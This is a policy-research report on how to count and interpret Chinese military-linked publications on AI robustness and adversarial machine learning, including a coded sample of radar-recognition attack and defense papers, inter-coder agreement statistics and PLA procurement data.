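### What the rankings imply about defense universities

ETO lists only the top ten organizations for each topic. Nine of the ten largest producers of adversarial machine-learning articles are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545. Wuhan University is tenth with 204. Neither the PLA's NUDT nor any of the Seven Sons is on the list, so each had at most 204 articles under its main name.

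The Seven Sons together therefore published at most 1,428 articles on adversarial machine learning, or 16 percent of the Chinese total. Two of them, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are among the world's ten largest producers of AI articles, with 9,020 and 9,137 articles respectively. Adversarial machine learning made up at most 2.3 percent of either university's AI output, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 percent at the six Chinese universities that rank in the top ten for both AI and adversarial machine learning. The gap is small and does not suggest that these two defense universities concentrate on the subject, at least in their English-language publications.

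Xidian University, seventh on the list with 227 articles, has the best-documented military link. It belongs to the Ministry of Education, but ASPI notes that China's defense-industry regulator and the military electronics company CETC jointly supervise it. An analyst could place it in either the civilian circle or the defense-industry circle, depending on how much weight they give that supervision.

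These limits are inexact because ETO does not merge an organization with its subsidiaries, so articles that list only a laboratory may be missing from the university's total. The 355 articles of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences also can't be added to the Academy's 545, because ETO credits an article in full to every organization listed on it, and many researchers list both.

### ASPI's adversarial AI category

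ASPI also runs a Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers in each field. Its adversarial AI category first appeared in ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) as "Adversarial AI – reverse engineering". For 2018 to 2022, China had 30.9 percent of the top-cited papers and the United States 25.1 percent. Seven of the ten leading institutions were Chinese, though the University of California system came first.

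In the August 2024 edition, which covers 2019 to 2023, China's share was almost unchanged at 31.1 percent, while the American share had dropped to 19.5 percent. ASPI changed its search terms between the two editions, which may account for some of that drop. ASPI's *Our Reports* (2024) lists the seven technologies in which the United States still led, and adversarial AI is not one of them. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, which covers the 2026 update, puts China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies but gives no separate percentage for adversarial AI.

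If an American and a Chinese researcher write a paper together, ETO credits each country with a full article, while ASPI credits each with half. ASPI's selection is also much smaller, with 8,409 papers on adversarial AI over 21 years, 977 of them in the top tenth, compared with roughly 33,000 articles over six years on ETO's page. ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation of the rankings, so outsiders can't check whether the category includes data poisoning or verification.

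Language is the more serious problem for anyone studying the PLA. Across all the technologies ASPI covers, 99.97 percent of the highly cited papers are in English, so a Chinese-language article on hardening a radar against deception has almost no chance of affecting the result.

ASPI comes closest to counting military-linked research by combining its Critical Technology Tracker with its list of defense universities. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) recommends reading the two side by side, and the expanded university list now includes each institution's rankings in critical technologies, according to the University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025). A subscriber may therefore be able to look up where NUDT ranks in adversarial AI, but the ranking would cover only the university's highly cited papers in English.

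### The missing intersection

The table sets out what each of the main studies covers. None of them counts papers on robustness by military-linked institutions.

| Study | Topic | Languages or sources | Institutions | Years | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murdick and colleagues | All AI | Chinese and English | PLA, police, armed police | 2010–2019 | A robustness category |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness clusters | Mostly English | All, by country | To 2020 | Military-linked authors |
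| ETO, AI safety | Broad AI safety | English | All, by country; top ten organizations | 2019–2024 | Military-linked authors, robustness |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning | Close to robustness | English | All, by country; top ten organizations | 2019–2024 | Military-linked authors |
| ASPI | Adversarial AI, top-cited only | Web of Science, 98% English | All, by country and institution | 2003–2023 | A combined military-linked total |
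| Concordia AI | Safety of frontier models | Preprints and papers | Chinese groups | 2023–2026 | Small models, military-linked authors |
| Stoff and colleagues | All subjects | English names in Dimensions | 45 defense laboratories with US co-authors | 2019–2025 | AI and robustness categories |

Analysts have therefore estimated the number of military papers on robustness only indirectly, by multiplying a count of military papers on all of AI by the share of AI research elsewhere that concerns robustness. The result depends almost entirely on that share. The share from CSET's clusters gave about 166 robustness papers by the security forces for 2010 to 2019. Adversarial machine learning's 2 percent share of China's English-language AI articles would give about 1,100. Neither share comes from military papers. The higher one also comes from 2019 to 2024, when the field was much larger than in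 most of the earlier decade, so it probably overstates the total.

An analyst could replace part of this guesswork with a direct count. This would mean matching ETO's published AI safety labels for works in OpenAlex to a table of military-linked institutions, then counting the papers in each circle. The labels cover all of AI safety, so the analyst would still have to pick out the robustness papers by keyword or by reading. The count would have the same gaps in affiliation data as OpenAlex and would cover only English titles and abstracts, so Chinese-language papers would need a separate search in CNKI or Wanfang.

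## Reading a sample of papers by military-linked authors

Nobody has published the direct count described above, and even a good one would count a paper on deceiving a radar the same as a paper on protecting it. Telling them apart requires reading them. Reading is slow, so analysts code a sample, which means recording the same few facts about each paper.

### Finding eighteen papers

A sample of 18 papers from 2021 to 2026, 12 of them from 2023 or later, shows how this works. Most came from searches that joined a topic to an institution:

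- "adversarial examples SAR automatic target recognition MSTAR robustness National University of Defense Technology"
- "Institute of Software Chinese Academy of Sciences neural network verification robustness"
- "Army Engineering University of PLA adversarial robustness neural networks"
- 智能雷达图像识别对抗研究进展 国防科技大学 雷达学报 (roughly "research progress on countermeasures in intelligent radar image recognition, NUDT, Journal of Radars")

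Other searches used researchers' names. The query for the PLA's Army Engineering University turned up a survey from Beihang, one of the Seven Sons, because general search engines match topics better than affiliations. Analysts can avoid this problem by searching the affiliation field directly in CNKI and similar databases.

The sample illustrates what such papers contain but does not measure how common each kind is. A search for NUDT and radar will return NUDT papers on radar, so finding them is not evidence of the university's priorities. Surveys are probably overrepresented because they mention many topics and so match almost any query. To estimate those proportions, an analyst would have to draw papers at random from the full list.

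The coding covers five points:

1. Whether the paper attacks AI systems, defends them, tests them or proves something about them. A paper can have more than one of these codes.
2. Whether the data are a civilian benchmark, such as everyday photographs, or military-type, such as radar images of tanks.
3. The innermost of the three circles (PLA, defense industry, civilian bodies with defense work) to which any author belongs.
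4. The funding that the authors acknowledge.
5. The motive that the authors state, which need not be the only one.

### Fooling a radar's recognition software

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. Software then identifies the objects in the picture. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from NUDT, studies how to fool this software and how to protect it.

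Earlier researchers had mostly borrowed attacks designed for photographs, which alter individual pixels. In the field, an attacker usually can't alter the pixels because the radar's owner produces the image, and can only change what the vehicle reflects. Peng and colleagues therefore allowed only changes that simple reflecting shapes, such as a metal corner, could cause. They tested the attack on MSTAR, a public US Air Force database of radar images of military vehicles. On average across eight neural networks, one simulated reflector fooled the software 53.7 percent of the time, two 77.1 percent and three 87.2 percent. In one example, a network misidentified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43 percent confidence.

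The researchers then trained one network on images containing such reflectors, and its accuracy under this attack rose by more than 40 percent on average. Training on ordinary pixel attacks, a standard academic defense, gave almost no protection. If that result holds for physical reflectors, a team could report good robustness on the usual tests and still have a radar that a few pieces of metal can deceive. But the researchers only simulated the reflectors, adding their calculated effects to existing images.

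Two years later, an overlapping NUDT team studied a harder case for the attacker in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024). They argue that earlier work was misleading because those experiments gave the attacker either the recognition network or the real radar images used to train it, both of which the owner would guard closely. Their attacker has only simulated images of its own vehicles. With each pixel's brightness allowed to change by at most about 6 percent, the best average success rate against eleven networks fell from roughly 80 percent to roughly 40 percent. The team then developed a method that recovers part of that drop.

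The paper presents this as a way to assess robustness and mentions military surveillance among the uses of the technology. The attacker it describes is an army hiding its vehicles from someone else's radar, which could equally be the PLA or one of its opponents.

### Defending a radar that tracks aircraft

Some radars produce a one-dimensional profile of how strongly each part of a target reflects along the line of sight, rather than a picture. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) tried to protect a small neural network that identifies aircraft from these profiles. Shen and Chen work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, and Zhong works at the National Key Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition in Changsha.

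Their defense has three layers. They train the network on adversarial examples, pass each incoming signal through a second network that removes noise, and check the result for anomalies. In tests on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target, the defense cut the attack success rate to 9.2 percent. It lowered accuracy on clean signals by 2.1 percentage points and added less than 20 percent to the processing time. Both effects matter for a radar, which has to identify targets quickly on limited hardware. The authors present the method as a practical way to resist interference.

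Telling three target types apart is easy compared with identifying targets in a real sky. The 9.2 percent figure also applies only to the three attacks tested, two standard ones and one carried over from another network. An attacker who knew about the defense could design a new attack against it.

### Making networks easier to verify

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the verification paper in the sample, comes from the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It addresses the reason proofs about neural networks are so hard to obtain.

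In a common type of network, each neuron either passes on its input or switches off. A proof has to cover every image within a small distance of the original. If a neuron stays on, or stays off, for all of those images, the verification software can treat it as fixed. Otherwise, it has to consider both possibilities. Ten undecided neurons give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. The software uses shortcuts to avoid checking them all, but undecided neurons can still make it slow or cause it to fail to reach an answer. Liu and colleagues train the network so that more of its neurons stay on or stay off across these images, which leaves fewer combinations to check.

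Neither the paper's subject nor its authors suggest a military purpose. The co-authors work at the Beijing company RealAI, other Chinese institutes and universities, and universities in Singapore and Liverpool. The paper belongs in a military-linked count only if the Institute of Software has documented defense work.

### A Chinese-language survey of radar deception

Literature surveys are useful to an analyst because their authors have already collected and sorted many papers. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published in the Chinese *Journal of Radars*, reviews attacks on radar image recognition and defenses against them. All five authors work at NUDT. The Chinese title uses 对抗, which here covers both adversarial attacks and defenses. The survey opens with the example of a self-propelled howitzer that a network mistakes for a bulldozer.

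Their tables list 18 attack studies and 9 defense studies, with the 2022 work on simulated reflectors in both lists. Eleven of the 18 attack studies consider only an attacker who knows everything about the network. Gao and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because the side using the radar and the side hiding from it know little about each other and exchange no information. Attacks without that knowledge take longer to compute and usually succeed less often.

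The survey also describes weaknesses in the defenses. Filtering the input lowers accuracy on clean images. Training on adversarial examples is slow, and the resulting network can't withstand a second round of attacks aimed at it. Software that detects manipulated images can't identify the target. Gao and colleagues conclude that the field's research is mostly limited to algorithms, has no reliable way to produce its attacks physically, and is still far from practical use.

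They found no public research on backdoors in radar image recognition, but they warn that a developer with few training images may start from someone else's network, which could contain a backdoor. They also report that nobody had proposed a defense for one-dimensional radar profiles, a problem Shen and colleagues worked on three years later. One later paper isn't enough to show a trend, but a count of papers would not have revealed the connection.

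*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a second Chinese survey, is more critical of the same attack research. It calls attacks based on simulated reflectors, including those in the 2022 NUDT paper, "pseudo-physical" because they alter the finished image rather than the process that produces it. In the survey's own tests, a network had to tell a T-72 tank from a BMP-2 infantry vehicle. Adding reflectors misled the network on 12.2 percent of images, and the most effective tuning of the reflectors raised this to 85.6 percent.

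In a separate test of one attack on ten networks, the average success rate ranged from 15.2 to 82.5 percent, depending on the network's design. An outsider who doesn't know which design a PLA radar uses can't tell which figure is closer to the attack's likely success rate against that radar.

### The rest of the sample

NUDT produced two more surveys. *Adversarial robustness of deep convolutional neural network-based image recognition models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers poisoning as well as attacks on finished systems, and lists the military among the sensitive fields where such attacks are a danger. Chen works at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers ways to measure robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024),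 the Beihang paper found in the Army Engineering University search, covers much the same subject.

*A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews one family of defenses. Five of the seven authors work at Yantai University, a civilian institution, but the corresponding author works at the PLA's Naval Aviation University. An analyst using an OpenAlex record that lists only the first author would count this as a civilian paper.

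The Shanghai institute appears again in *A Review on Intelligent Radar Target Recognition Methods* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey in the journal 《空天防御》 ("air and space defense"). The survey starts from the problem that false targets and camouflage are making traditional recognition methods less effective.

Six papers are about software that finds objects in photographs or video:

- *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) covers stickers that work from several viewpoints and cut the performance of four common detectors by 74.29 percent on average.
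- *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) covers printed patches that hide objects from aerial cameras, with some physical trials on scale models.
- *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) concerns camouflage for vehicles.
- *RFLA* (2023) uses reflected light.
- *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) includes a passage on deceiving military surveillance drones.
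- *PADetBench* (2024) compares 23 published attacks on the recognition of vehicles, people and traffic signs, all in the same driving simulator.

The last paper, *The art of defense* (2021), is about protecting networks by misleading the attacker. Most of its authors work or study at Tsinghua.

An analyst would have to confirm the author affiliations in the six detection papers, and most of those in Ruan and colleagues, before counting the papers as military-linked. The table marks their circle as open. A dash marks a point that has not been coded yet. NSFC is the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research.

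| Paper | Work | Data | Circle | Funding | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | Attack and defense | Radar, military vehicles | PLA | — | Safer recognition; military use named |
| Peng and colleagues (2024) | Attack | Radar, real and simulated | PLA | — | Assessing robustness; military use named |
| Gao and colleagues | Survey: attack and defense | Radar, mostly military vehicles | PLA | NSFC | Protecting radar recognition |
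| Sun and colleagues | Survey: attack, defense, testing | Photographs and radar | PLA | NSFC | Use in sensitive fields; military named |
| Li and colleagues | Survey: testing | Image classification | PLA | NSFC, Hunan Province | Evaluating robustness |
| Sui and colleagues | Survey: defense | General | PLA | — | Use in security-sensitive fields |
| Shen and colleagues | Defense | Radar, air targets | Defense industry | — | Resisting interference |
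| Xu and colleagues | Survey: recognition methods | Radar | Defense industry | — | Coping with decoys; military use named |
| *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* | Survey: testing | Image recognition | Defense industry | — | Assessing robustness |
| *The art of defense* | Defense | — | Civilian | — | Misleading attackers |
| Liu and colleagues | Proof | — | Civilian or none | — | Easier verification |
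| Ruan and colleagues | Survey: attack, with new tests | Radar, military vehicles | Open | NSFC | More realistic attacks |
| *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* | Attack | Simulated objects | Open | — | Attacks that work from many angles |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* | Attack | Aerial images | Open | — | Stronger attacks; a common benchmark |
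| *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* | Attack | Vehicles | Open | — | Physical camouflage |
| *RFLA* | Attack | — | Open | NSFC | Stealthy physical attacks |
| *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* | Survey: attack | General, some aerial | Open | — | Reviewing the field; military use named |
| *PADetBench* | Testing | Driving simulator | Open | — | Fair comparison of attacks |

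### What a total would have hidden

Nine of the 18 papers have a confirmed author in the PLA or defense-industry circle, and six of those nine are surveys. The other three, two by Peng's teams and one by Shen and colleagues, each report a new method. The searches favored surveys, which explains some of this, but even in a full count an institution could raise its ranking by summarizing other people's work.

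Whether the sample leans toward attack or defense depends on author affiliations that are still unconfirmed. Of all 18 papers, seven deal only with attacks, three only with defense, and three with both. Four are about testing or proof, and the review by Xu and colleagues is about recognition in general. Among the nine confirmed papers, one is only about attacks and two are only about defense. If all seven unconfirmed papers also had military-linked authors, there would be seven attack papers and two defense papers. An analyst could therefore report that Chinese military researchers lean toward defense or that they lean heavily toward attacks, depending on a few title pages that haven't been checked.

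The 18 attack and 9 defense studies that Gao and colleagues list are somewhat better evidence because they come from a review of the field rather than a handful of searches, but they include civilian authors. The two-to-one ratio may also reflect research in general more than anyone's intentions. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one network, while a defense has to survive whatever attacks the reviewers think of. Many attack papers, including the 2024 one from NUDT, also present their attacks as tests.

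Funding acknowledgments are misleading when read alone. All five papers with coded funding acknowledge the NSFC, and none acknowledges a defense program. Three of the five come from NUDT, and two of those three were written entirely by researchers at a PLA university. An analyst who identified military research by its grants would have classified all three as civilian.

The military-type data are mostly public and mostly foreign. In Gao and colleagues' table of studies on radar images, 13 of the 14 attack studies and 8 of the 9 defense studies use MSTAR. The vehicles in Ruan and colleagues' tests, such as the T-72, are Soviet designs. Using the same images makes results comparable across laboratories, but the term "military-type data" does not imply that the data came from the PLA.

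Five of the nine confirmed papers come from NUDT, and four of those are wholly or partly about radar. The search terms favored that result, but the papers come from several parts of the university, including its electronic science and systems engineering colleges and its Test Center in Xi'an. Li Liu, a co-author of both papers by Peng's teams, is listed under systems engineering in 2022 and electronic science in 2024, so counts by college would be unreliable. The Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute appears twice, both times on radar recognition. Beihang's one paper is about assessment. The sample contains no confirmed paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University, no experiment on backdoors, and no proof-related work from the two inner circles.

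The papers are also not independent of one another. Ruan and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, the 2022 paper by Peng's team and *RFLA*. Following reference lists is an efficient way to enlarge a sample, but it favors papers that specialists already know about over isolated work in less prominent journals.

### When two coders disagree

Two careful people would fill in this table differently, and they might disagree first about which papers belong in it. Xu and colleagues discuss decoys and camouflage, which can defeat recognition software, but a strict reader could say their main subject is recognition.

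The 2024 NUDT paper is also hard to code, because its experiments are attacks but its stated aim is to assess robustness. The type of data can be hard to code too. Three of the four attack studies on one-dimensional profiles that Gao and colleagues list use the same three aircraft: the An-26, a transport, the Yak-42, an airliner, and a small Cessna. The three air targets of Shen and colleagues may be the same ones. These data would count as military if coded by the type of radar, but might not if coded by the aircraft.

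Affiliations cause the most consequential disagreements. *The art of defense* has an author who graduated from NUDT in 2011 and was studying for a master's degree at Tsinghua when the paper came out. He could be a former cadet or a serving officer, and his biography doesn't settle which. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* has an author who holds a degree from Northwestern Polytechnical University and is an associate editor of a journal on weapons testing, but neither fact is an affiliation. The paper by Shen and colleagues would move from the defense-industry circle to the PLA circle if the Changsha laboratory turned out to be part of NUDT, which is also in Changsha.

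Written rules settle many of these cases in advance. For example, a rule could be that only an affiliation printed on the paper counts, never a degree. To find out how well the rules work, two people code the same papers separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of papers on which they agree, but this flatters them, since two people who guessed at random would also agree on some papers. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

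κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose both coders must say whether each of the 18 papers is an attack paper. One says yes to the three papers that cover attack and defense, and the other says no. They agree on everything else, so one marks ten papers as attacks and the other marks seven. They agree on 15 of 18, or 83 percent. By chance they would agree on

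pₑ = (10/18 × 7/18) + (8/18 × 11/18) ≈ 0.49

which gives a kappa of about 0.67. Most researchers would accept that figure, though a single unclear rule has caused all of the disagreement and one more sentence in the instructions would remove it.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more for the screening step. ETO's staff and outside researchers agreed on 75 percent of the articles. If both groups marked about 30 percent as relevant, they would have agreed on 58 percent by chance, for a kappa of only about 0.4.

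Kappa can mislead when a code is rare. If one coder finds a single defense-funded paper among the 18 and the other finds none, they agree on 94 percent of papers, but kappa is exactly 0. Listing the disputed papers is more useful in such cases. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. In the example with attack papers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1. With 200 papers and the same pattern of answers, it would run from about 0.57 to 0.78.

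The circles are ordered, so confusing the PLA with the defense industry is a smaller error than confusing it with a civilian university. Weighted kappa takes this into account. Coders should calculate it before they discuss their differences, since discussion raises agreement without making the written rules clearer to the next person who uses them.

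## What publication counts show about PLA priorities

NUDT may have published papers on fooling radar recognition software because the PLA worries about its radars, or because a group of academics found a subject that journals like to publish. Reading the papers more closely won't settle why they were written.

### Reasons to read papers as priorities

Military researchers' employer pays them and sets their broad direction. A series of papers that runs for years takes salaries, students and computing time, so somebody with a budget must at least have tolerated it. Sometimes the commitment is explicit. NUDT has a State Key Laboratory for Automated Target Recognition, and *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) cites a state-run news outlet that called giving missiles a "super-powerful brain" the laboratory's "lifelong pursuit". This is probably the Changsha laboratory behind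 the three-layer radar defense, in which case the paper on that defense belongs in the PLA circle. Setting up a laboratory for one task shows that the state is interested in it, and the laboratory's papers on robustness are part of that task.

The topics also suit the organizations that publish on them. Murdick and colleagues considered the security forces' AI papers consistent with Chinese doctrine. The Navy publishes on radar clutter and the Rocket Force on missile guidance, as one would expect. Fedasiuk and colleagues found similar matches between research and purchases. Army-sponsored research tends to be about moving robots over difficult terrain, and the Army bought autonomous ground vehicles. Most Air Force papers on AI concerned autonomous flight, and several of its ten public AI contracts in 2020 were for flight control.

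The security forces' AI papers grew by about 18 percent a year from 2017 to 2019 while their total output fell by about 3 percent a year, so AI's share of their papers grew by about 22 percent a year (1.18 / 0.97 ≈ 1.22). Delays in recording papers lower both counts, so their effect largely cancels out in the ratio. The forces appear to have moved people into AI from other subjects.

That argument holds for AI as a whole but not for robustness, where ETO's English-language data on adversarial machine learning show no such shift.

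### Reasons not to

Secrecy is the most serious objection. Chinese journals in defense-related fields commonly ask for a certificate from the author's employer that a manuscript contains no secrets, so an employer can stop any paper. The effect on a count depends on whether employers hold back robustness work more often than other AI work:

published robustness papers / published other AI papers = (R / O) × (p_R / p_O)

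Publication counts can misstate how much of a laboratory's work concerns robustness, because it may publish that work at a different rate from the rest. A laboratory might run 100 AI projects, 10 of them on robustness, and publish 60 percent of the other 90, at one paper per project. If it publishes only 20 percent of its robustness work, because the papers would reveal weaknesses in real equipment, an analyst sees 2 robustness papers among 56, or about 4 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, because the experiments use public American radar images and reveal nothing sensitive, the analyst sees 9 among 63, or about 14 percent.

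Trends in the published ratio are more reliable than its level. As long as p_R / p_O stays the same, the real ratio doubles when the published one does. But if censors tighten the rules for one subject, a growing program can appear to shrink. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

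Career incentives also distort the counts. Chinese universities have long weighed the number of papers when deciding on promotions, and many required doctoral students to publish before they could graduate. In 2020 the education and science ministries told institutions to give less weight to indexed papers and to stop paying cash rewards for them, though outsiders can't easily tell how far PLA universities complied. Rewarding quantity favors papers that take less work, which may be one reason for the many surveys in the sample described above.

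Researchers also follow popular topics, and adversarial examples have been popular worldwide since about 2017. Some of the apparent growth may be relabeling. An engineer who once wrote about filtering radar clutter can add a small neural network, and the next paper will count as AI research even though the laboratory's purpose has not changed.

Convenient data, such as the public MSTAR radar images, also influence what researchers study. Three CSET researchers write in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the PLA lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. An NUDT team that trains models on radar images of Soviet-designed tanks might have no better data, might have better data that it can't publish, or might want to satisfy reviewers.

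The PLA's idea of "intelligentization" is so vague that almost any AI topic fits it. This weakens the argument from doctrine, because a match between research topics and doctrine is informative only if some plausible set of topics would not have matched.

### Observations that would tell the two readings apart

PLA researchers should behave much like civilian academics with the same skills if careers and fashion drive these papers, but differently if the PLA's needs do.

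| Observation | Expected if need drives the papers | Expected if careers and fashion do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Output rises after exercises, new doctrine or new equipment | Output follows international conferences by a year or two | Chinese output as a whole rose with the worldwide wave |
| Topic mix | Far more radar, sonar and infrared than at civilian universities | About the same mix | Four of five NUDT papers in the sample concern radar, but the searches favored radar |
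| Realism | Attacks that an enemy could carry out, tested on Chinese sensors | Pixel changes to public images | NUDT teams chose more realistic attackers but kept to public or simulated data |
| Follow-up | Field trials, or sudden silence from a productive team | A move to the next popular subject | Open |
| Weaker rewards for papers after 2020 | Little change | Fewer surveys and derivative papers | Open |

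The topic mix is the easiest to check. An analyst could run the same search on every AI paper from NUDT and from two or three civilian universities of similar size, then compare the shares devoted to robustness and, within that, to military sensors. In ETO's rankings, which are a rough version of this test, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology showed no special concentration on adversarial machine learning. That favors the second reading, although the papers closest to weapons are probably in Chinese.

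In 2024, Peng and colleagues made their attack setting more realistic by giving the attacker less information. A team that only wanted impressive numbers would not have done this, because it makes attacks harder. But reviewers like new problems, so the team may have chosen the harder setting to help get the paper published.

Whether a team publishes follow-up papers is the most interesting measure and the hardest to interpret. If a team's papers stop, its members may have retired, moved to a renamed institution or begun secret work. An analyst would have to trace each author, because a search under the old institution's name would miss those who moved.

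### What the PLA bought in 2020

Procurement records are a useful comparison because they reflect spending rather than mentions in an abstract. CSET published *Harnessed Lightning*, the first of its large studies of such records, in October 2021. The study is now dated, but its method and figures still help show what procurement data can do.

Fedasiuk and colleagues began with 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of the 18,354 public contract awards among them, 523 had titles containing one of 14 broad keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They checked these by hand and discarded 180, including contracts for ordinary factory automation. The remaining 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards, were related to AI or autonomy.

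| Application | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other (by subtraction) | 41 | 12% |

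Only 205 of the contracts listed a price, and those averaged about $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. To estimate total spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues applied AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion, which gave $1.6 billion a year. They call this a floor because they think the most expensive AI projects are secret. But the calculation assumes that AI contracts are as large as other equipment contracts, so the figure could be too high if they are smaller.

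The sorting of contracts into categories is also uncertain. Fedasiuk and colleagues checked their coding with a language-model tool, whose labels matched theirs on 50 percent of contracts at first and on 62 percent after they corrected some of their own. A category with 14 or 15 contracts could easily have held 10 or 20. The list also contains at least one probable false match, a contract for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software management system. That phrase almost certainly translates 自主可控, a stock expression for replacing foreign technology with domestic technology.

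Comparing the contracts with papers gives mixed results. Computer vision accounted for 42 percent of the 13,093 papers that Murdick and colleagues sorted by topic, and Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the share of PLA-sponsored papers on recognizing military targets rises every year. Yet only 4 percent of the contracts were for target recognition. Fedasiuk and colleagues attribute the gap to this research being mostly aspirational so far, which makes sense if papers come years before purchases. The categories also don't match, since drones and surveillance systems use computer vision too.

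Chinese strategists write constantly about AI for commanders, but the study found only 15 contracts for it, which makes command and control a harder case for anyone who relies on doctrine. Fedasiuk and colleagues suggest that the important contracts are classified, and they may be right. But if analysts treat the contracts they find as support for the doctrine and assume that any missing ones are secret, no contract data could ever count against the doctrine.

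Public purchases can be misleading on their own, as the Rocket Force shows. Its papers, on missile guidance, give a much more believable picture of the interests of China's missile force than its purchases do. It awarded four public AI contracts in the period, for maintenance forecasting, robotics, a "smart communications warehouse" and a tethered drone, which alone would suggest that it is mainly interested in logistics.

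The PLA classifies its notices very unevenly. About a quarter of all notices in the dataset were confidential or secret, but the share was 12 percent for contract awards and 52 percent for "requirements", in which a unit describes a capability it lacks. Outsiders therefore can't read about half of the requirements, which are the best evidence of priorities.

### What it asked for in 2023 and 2024

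CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued between January 1, 2023, and December 31, 2024. These requests show what the PLA wanted, whether or not anyone supplied it. The researchers found them with keywords and a language model, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset, checking the original Chinese where it mattered. This first report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and mostly leaves robotics, vehicles and satellites for later papers.

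The main finding is that the PLA asked for AI in every domain of warfare. The requests included systems to help commanders decide, tools to sharpen weak sensor signals, and software to combine data from many sensors. Requests for AI to detect ships and submarines and to counter American satellites stood out. Most budgets were small, and CSET reports that contractors often had only three to six months, which it takes as a sign of experimentation. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

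Neither study supports a growth rate. The newer dataset has about 375 documents a month, nearly nine times the older one's 43 or so, but the older figure counts contracts and the newer one counts requests, some of which never led to a contract. The newer study also defines AI more broadly, including data labeling, virtual reality and specialized chips.

Topics are also hard to compare. Systems for helping commanders, which barely appeared in 2020, are prominent in the newer study, partly because CSET set out to study command and related functions. Their prominence in the report therefore doesn't mean they are common among the 9,000 requests. CSET chose not to count requests by technique or military task because many are too vague or involve several at once. It reports only the concentrations it noticed.

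Public requests also have a bias, almost opposite to that of papers. CSET believes that the PLA publishes them largely to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry. The PLA would have no reason to publish requests for work it prefers to do in its own laboratories or at its own test ranges, which plausibly includes testing a weapon's AI.

### Whether the PLA has asked for robustness

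Neither study counts tenders for robustness, adversarial defense or AI testing, or has a category for them. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the Pentagon lists "test, evaluation, validation, and verification" as one of its four areas of autonomy research, but their own seven application categories include nothing like it. A contract to test a drone's vision system would have gone under vehicles, target recognition or "Other".

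Their keywords could also have missed such contracts. A title such as 深度神经网络鲁棒性测试平台 ("platform for testing the robustness of deep neural networks") contains none of the 14 terms. The search would find it if the title used 深度学习 ("deep learning") instead of 深度神经网络 ("deep neural networks"), because 学习 ("learning") is on the list.

The table lists the closest items that the two studies describe.

| Request or contract | Study | Does it qualify? |
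|---|---|---|
| "Trusted" radar target detection in a changing electromagnetic environment, for an Air Force unit | 2020 contracts | Possibly; the title doesn't say how far the detection relies on AI |
| Test technology for a drone that jams microwave signals, for an Army test base | 2020 contracts | Testing of a drone, not of an AI model |
| Automated code-testing platform, for the Academy of Military Sciences | 2020 contracts | Probably not; it tests software in general |
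| Face recognition with protection against spoofing | 2023–2024 requests | Yes, as a defense against deliberate deception |
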